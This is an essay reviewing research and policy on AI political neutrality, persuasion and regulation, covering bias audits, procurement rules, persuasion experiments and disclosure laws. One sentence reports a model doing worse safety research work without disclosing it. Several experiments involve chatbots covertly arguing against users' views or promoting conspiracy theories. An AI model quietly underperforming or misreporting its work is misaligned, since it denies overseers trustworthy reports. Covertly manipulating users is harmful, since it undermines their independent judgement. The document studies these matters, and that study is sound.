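Whether a model counts as neutral depends on the definition of neutrality. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) counts an answer as neutral if people on both sides approve of it. By that measure, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's won less approval than the paper showed was possible. Balanced answers lost less than 10% of the approval that one-sided answers could win, but average approval from either side rarely exceeded 0.70. A model can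 evidently give both sides equal attention and still please one of them more. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

Two European tests found no strong party bias in most models. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish issues. The models favoured no party and were mostly near the centre, although Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. This measures political balance rather than accuracy, because the evidence does not necessarily support the centrist position in Swedish politics.

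In *Polistemics* (2026), models scored 94–99% for even-handedness between German parties under baseline conditions, but the differences between parties grew when the models were given imperfect information. The average gap between the best- and worst-scoring parties was 4.7 points for GPT, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen, a Chinese model. An auditor who gave the models only good information would have missed much of this difference in treatment.

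An auditor using a new account would also miss the effects of personalisation. Just before the November 2026 American elections, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same questions with its memory on and off. In preliminary results, memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The effect is small, and it is hard for a user to notice because it seems to come from what the answers emphasise. ChatGPT recommended a vote outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

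Chatbots that search the web can also draw on partisan sources. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* leaves web search out of its test because separate systems choose the sources. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit of chatbots' sources by NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sites. Of 168 election answers from seven chatbots, 48.2% cited partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

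None of these tests would show whether a model gives honest help with AI risk, the subject Finnveden most wants advice on. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

### Institutions, and reasons to found them early

Finnveden wants someone to start a research organisation that would use the most advanced AI in-house and publish thorough reviews of the evidence on important topics. He takes GiveWell as his example. It recommends charities, and many people trust it because it explains its research in enough detail for critics to spot-check the work. With AI, a group could do the same for social science, forecasting or the technical questions behind a policy.

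As a model for AI advice in government, Finnveden points to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives the US Congress non-partisan estimates of what laws will cost. Congress created it in the 1970s, partly to depend less on the Office of Management and Budget, an executive agency whose director the president appoints. Finnveden cites a survey in which more than 30 economists agreed that the CBO's forecasts had been credible for both parties' proposals, and none disagreed. A similar agency for AI advice would make the government less dependent on AI companies and on advice from a president's own staff. Alternatively, the government could require all its AI to be neutral and honest, and have a non-partisan body verify this.

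He also suggests tools that explain fast-moving events to officials, or help the public with difficult subjects and big decisions. Campaigners could press AI companies to make their chatbots more neutral and better at citing sources and checking facts. Changing those chatbots would reach the most people, but only if the companies agreed.

Finnveden gives two reasons for starting such work early. One is that the first organisation to fill a niche may keep a lasting advantage in reputation, because it will always have the longest track record. The other is what he calls a "veil of ignorance": people accept a method more readily before they know its conclusions. For example, a legislator who believes that a higher minimum wage doesn't reduce employment will expect a good AI review to support her view, so she may promise to give such reviews weight. Once a review contradicts her view, she has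 a motive to call the method unreliable, but this is harder if she has already praised it in public.

### The American neutrality rules

In July 2025 the US government adopted something close to Finnveden's requirement for neutral and honest AI. President Trump's executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids it from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

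The order gives the veil-of-ignorance argument only weak support. People in both parties could accept most of its wording on truth-seeking without knowing whose claims a truthful model would contradict. But its drafters already knew which answers they disliked. The order names one side's ideas as its example of dogma and objects to an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. It also needed no agreement from its opponents, whereas Finnveden's argument is about getting rivals to commit in advance.

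The rules on checking are also weak. The Office of Management and Budget, the agency Congress wanted to depend on less, wrote the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It requires agencies to ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask for bias test results, but they don't have to. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise. A Pentagon memo of October 2026 makes compliance mandatory and, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026), also relies on information from the contractor.

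The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, has since moved away from the order's language. Its new contract clause drops most references to "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, but the government may run its own tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

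*‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports mixed reactions to the clause from lawyers and campaigners. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, said the changes reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still try to coerce a vendor, though less easily than under earlier drafts.

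Neither the order nor the budget office's guidance creates a non-partisan verifier. Vendors supply the evidence, and agencies under the president judge it. Universities and other outside groups test models, and Anthropic is working with three organisations on a review of how its models handle free expression and political conversations. But none of these groups has an official role comparable to the Congressional Budget Office's, and they can test a model's answers far more easily than its training.

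### What exists, and who will trust it

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools in enough detail for someone to start building them, and gives rough costs for several. One would use AI to extend community notes from the social network X to the whole internet. On X, these notes add context to a post when readers across the political spectrum find the notes helpful. Writing them with AI would cost roughly 1 to 10 cents per tweet-length passage. Bots had begun writing notes on X by late 2025.

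Another tool would collect a public figure's past statements and check factual claims against primary sources, predictions against what happened, and promises against what the person did. Forethought estimates this would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person, and says early prototypes exist. It expects bigger problems from lawsuits and from unreliable people who attack their ratings.

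Forethought also proposes "epistemic virtue evals", a public set of tests for AI systems that could supply much of Finnveden's audit. In one test, called a flip test, the evaluator describes the same misconduct twice, attributing it once to the model's developer and once to a competitor, and checks whether the model's judgement changes. Another would check whether a model changes its answers to suit the user's views.

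The Future of Life Foundation, which supports new organisations, ran a fellowship for projects of this kind in 2025. According to a reply in the discussion on Forethought's newsletter, several of the projects were continuing, some with the foundation's support, but further fellowships were uncertain. Forecasting companies have made more progress. FutureSearch, for example, was already using AI for forecasts and other hard questions by August 2024. Forecasters can earn trust more easily because customers can compare their predictions with what happens.

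Most tools have no such record, and this matters more as tools get easier to build. In their April 2026 article for Forethought, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden wrote that the main bottleneck two years earlier had been the quality of the underlying models. By 2026 many useful tools could have run on existing models, but nobody had done the work to build them. As AI takes over that work, they expect the bottlenecks to become computing power, ways of telling whether an answer is good, and people's willingness to adopt and trust the tools.

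Trust lock-in becomes dangerous when the trusted tool is a bad one. Someone with an agenda could build an adviser that claims to be neutral but manipulates its users. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think it more likely that a mediocre tool gets established first, then recommends itself and disparages its rivals because that is profitable. They worry most about tools that judge what is misinformation, since a widely trusted one would have enormous influence. They propose making tools open to inspection so that people can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. Organisations with good incentives but little money could evaluate the tools that richer ones build.

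Finnveden also wants people to launch some tools early, before they are very good, which might seem to invite the same lock-in. He replies that some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway, and that it might be bad if people who worry about lock-in left it to others. This is a good reason for careful developers to enter the market, but a weaker reason to hurry, because a careful team that launches a poor tool too soon could itself become the mediocre incumbent that better tools can't displace.

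## Detecting and restricting AI persuasion

Finnveden expected AI to become significantly more persuasive than people, and in text conversations it already is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of a non-political chat.

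| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for a £1,000 prize. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity before.

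The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

Five to ten months later, the shift the AI produced had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

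These participants had agreed to a conversation with someone who would try to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to an ordinary chatbot, an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation, or a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

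The covert effect may be small partly because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. A campaign that texts voters, however, chooses the subject. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of American campaigns that used AI to text voters before the November midterms, sometimes to change their minds. These bots may well work better than what they replace, since Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found leading models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But voters can ignore a text, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the laboratory results have not led to real-world persuasion. Because covert persuasion would be hard to spot, Tadepalli's argument is weaker evidence than the eight-week experiment.

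### Whether truth has an advantage

Finnveden cited an early test called "web of lies" as a sign of asymmetric persuasion, which favours true claims over false ones. Newer experiments are less encouraging. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

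| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

On average, then, truth had no consistent advantage unless someone instructed the model to be accurate. Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory when the researchers told it to promote one, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

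Some other results favoured the truth. In the experiment with GPT-4o's safeguards removed, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. A correction straight after the conversation more than reversed the increase in false belief. The share of people willing to post publicly in support of their theory fell by about 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but rose by no more than 9 after any model argued for it.

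AI can correct false beliefs even about recent events. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes conversations that reduced such belief about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk, although there was no large body of corrective evidence to draw on. But this ability offers little protection if whoever controls the model can instruct it to spread false beliefs. The asymmetry Finnveden wants seems to depend mostly on how developers build and instruct their models, and much less on any resistance users have to falsehood.

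### Training a detector

One defence is an AI that warns people about misleading arguments. Finnveden takes the method from Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI. In outline:

1. Collect arguments for claims that experimenters know to be true and for claims they know to be false.
2. Have an AI find features that are commoner in the arguments for false claims, and describe each one so that a person could recognise it.
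3. Train a narrower AI to flag those features.
4. Have people check a random sample of the flags.

A flag is evidence that an argument may be deceptive, but it isn't proof. Suppose a feature is three times as common in deceptive arguments as in honest ones. Finding it triples the odds of deception. For a reader who already thought deception 10% likely, the odds go from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, or 25%. A 50% suspicion rises to 75%. But if only 1% of a chatbot's arguments are deceptive, about 97% of the flags will be false alarms.

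The conspiracy experiments show how a persuader can weaken such a signal. When standard GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, 22.8% of its checkable claims were clearly false, about five times the 4.5% when it argued against one. When the researchers told the model to be accurate, the shares were 5.9% and 4.0%. A false claim then revealed little about which side the model was arguing, but the model still raised belief in the theories.

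Davidson suggests going beyond existing arguments by training AIs to persuade people of both truths and falsehoods, so that the detector can learn to recognize new methods before anyone uses them in earnest. Critics replied that this research would also show criminals and autocrats how to manipulate people. One compared it to experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The objection applies much less to collecting existing arguments, which creates no new methods. How much it counts against Davidson's proposal depends on whether others would discover the methods anyway and whether defences would spread faster than the methods.

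Another critic asked how the method could work in philosophy, where there is no agreed list of true and false claims to train on. Finnveden hopes that lessons from questions with known answers will transfer. Davidson himself thinks the approach could have fairly large benefits, or hardly any if developers solve the biggest problems anyway or if manipulation depends too much on its context. He also thinks useful results could take a lot of work.

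### Rules for campaign chatbots

A detector helps only people who use one, so Finnveden also wants legislation, though he isn't sure what it should require. He thinks the most natural target is content that an AI produces live and a political campaign pays for, such as the text conversations of the 2026 midterms. He suggests the law could require a citation for every claim, and he wouldn't mind if this made the bots too dull to use.

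A citation rule would catch a bot that invents a crime statistic, provided somebody checks the source. Voters are unlikely to check. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. To check the sources themselves, a regulator or a rival campaign would need access to the conversations.

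The rule would miss true statements that support a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues found that standard GPT-4o still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate.

A citation rule might also do little to reduce persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Models prompted to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models prompted only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A well-enforced citation rule would help counter that loss of accuracy, but a campaign could still overwhelm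 voters with sourced claims. Limiting the length and speed of replies cut the AI's effect by 4.2 points in the 2026 experiments, but would presumably weaken honest campaigns too.

Finnveden's other rule for campaigns would require bots to be consistent, so a bot could not tell farmers that a candidate will keep a subsidy while telling taxpayers that she will abolish it. Forethought's August 2024 follow-up extends the idea to all AI, with a proposed law against systematically making directly contradictory statements to different audiences or in different contexts.

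A regulator could test for consistency by posing as different voters, but could not catch a bot that tells each group only about the promises that group will like. Consistency would also remove little of AI's persuasive power, since information about the individual user added only 0.43 points on average in the 2025 experiments. The stronger reason for the rule is that voters can't hold a candidate to a promise if everyone heard a different one.

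Existing European law is much weaker than either rule. Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisements to carry a label identifying them as political, the sponsor's name, and an explanation of how personal data was used to choose their audience. The regulation does not cover AI chatbots, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026).

### Paying for favourable answers

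Finnveden suggests restricting or banning deals in which one organisation pays another to change what its chatbot says. A ban would stop a drug company from paying for a chatbot to recommend its painkiller, or a political party from paying for more favourable answers about its leader. It would need an exception for businesses that hire a developer to build their own customer-service bot, since customers know the bot represents the business.

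The rule would not cover a developer that favours its own products or its owner's politics, because nobody pays it to do so. It also would not cover anyone who fills the web with slanted pages for chatbots to cite.

Current law mostly allows advertisers to pay for promotion if they disclose it. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices bans traders from paying for promotion in editorial content without making this clear to consumers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising, including endorsements that hide a payment. These rules cover commerce, so they offer little protection against someone who pays to influence a chatbot's political answers. They matter more now that chatbots carry advertising. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and promised to label them and keep them from influencing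 the chatbot's answers.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Lawmakers have made the most progress on disclosure. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. A 2018 California law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A 2025 California law requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person might think they were human.

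Such laws cover a bot that poses as a campaign volunteer, but most of the evidence suggests that they don't make the bot less persuasive. Some early studies in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) found that people were less persuaded by arguments labelled as AI-written. But *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness among messages labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written or left unlabelled, although nearly everyone believed the labels.

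Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the European approach in live conversations a week before Article 50 took effect. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on a campaign's behalf. The chatbot shifted opinion by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Almost everyone knew they were talking to an AI even without the label. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal, and their opinions shifted by only 6.3 points.

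A less specific warning may also work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation gave some protection.

Disclosing a bot's purpose might even favour the truth. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that AI conversations against conspiracy theories worked just as well when the AI disclosed its persuasive goal, and became much weaker only when researchers told the AI to argue without facts and evidence. The two experiments used different topics and participants, so the comparison is only suggestive. A law requiring bots to disclose their purpose would also depend on campaigns reporting their instructions honestly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They warn that the effect may fade as people get used to the notices.

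### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in an AI's output that software can detect. It could help an investigator discover that 500 letters to a newspaper came from one model, even if the senders didn't disclose it. The software would miss text that somebody has reworded, and output from an openly available model whose user has switched the watermark off. It also can't distinguish a false letter from a true one. The experiments on labelling suggest that readers would be about as persuaded as before if websites turned watermarks into visible labels.

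Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, sound and video in a machine-readable form. California's AI Transparency Act, which lawmakers postponed to August 2026, requires large providers to mark images, video and audio, but not text, the medium used in nearly all the persuasion experiments.

### Banning manipulation or falsehood

A law could also target bad persuasion itself. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban should cover a chatbot that tricks a pensioner out of his savings, but it is much less clear that a changed vote counts as significant harm.

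The ban relies on a distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them. Simon (2026) draws this distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. It is sound in principle, but hard to apply to a bot that gives more reasons than anyone can inspect during the conversation. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made an average of 37 checkable claims in 14 minutes.

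Forethought's follow-up discusses banning AI from stating blatant falsehoods. Finnveden thinks a ban might be good if judges applied it reasonably and set a high threshold, but very bad if it were used to advance political agendas. A government that could impose fines when a chatbot denied the official account of a scandal would have a strong reason to call awkward claims false. Even honest officials would make mistakes. If they treated every conspiracy theory in Costello and colleagues' experiments as false, they would suppress the 2% that the fact-check rated true. American courts would be another obstacle, since in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals.

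To avoid bad rules, Finnveden suggests testing them before enacting them. Experimenters would have an AI argue for true and false claims, with and without a rule, and measure how much the rule reduced its persuasiveness in each case. They would also check how much less useful the rule made the AI for honest purposes. A good rule would make the AI much less persuasive when it argued for false claims, while barely reducing its persuasiveness for true ones.

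The conspiracy experiments come close to such a trial. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success in promoting the theories from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its success in arguing against them fell only from 12.9 to 11.0, a drop that could easily be chance. That is good evidence for an accuracy requirement on developers, who control the model's instructions. It is weaker evidence for how a campaign would respond to the same requirement, because a campaign would look for ways around it. A realistic trial would therefore include a team paid to persuade people of falsehoods without breaking the rule.
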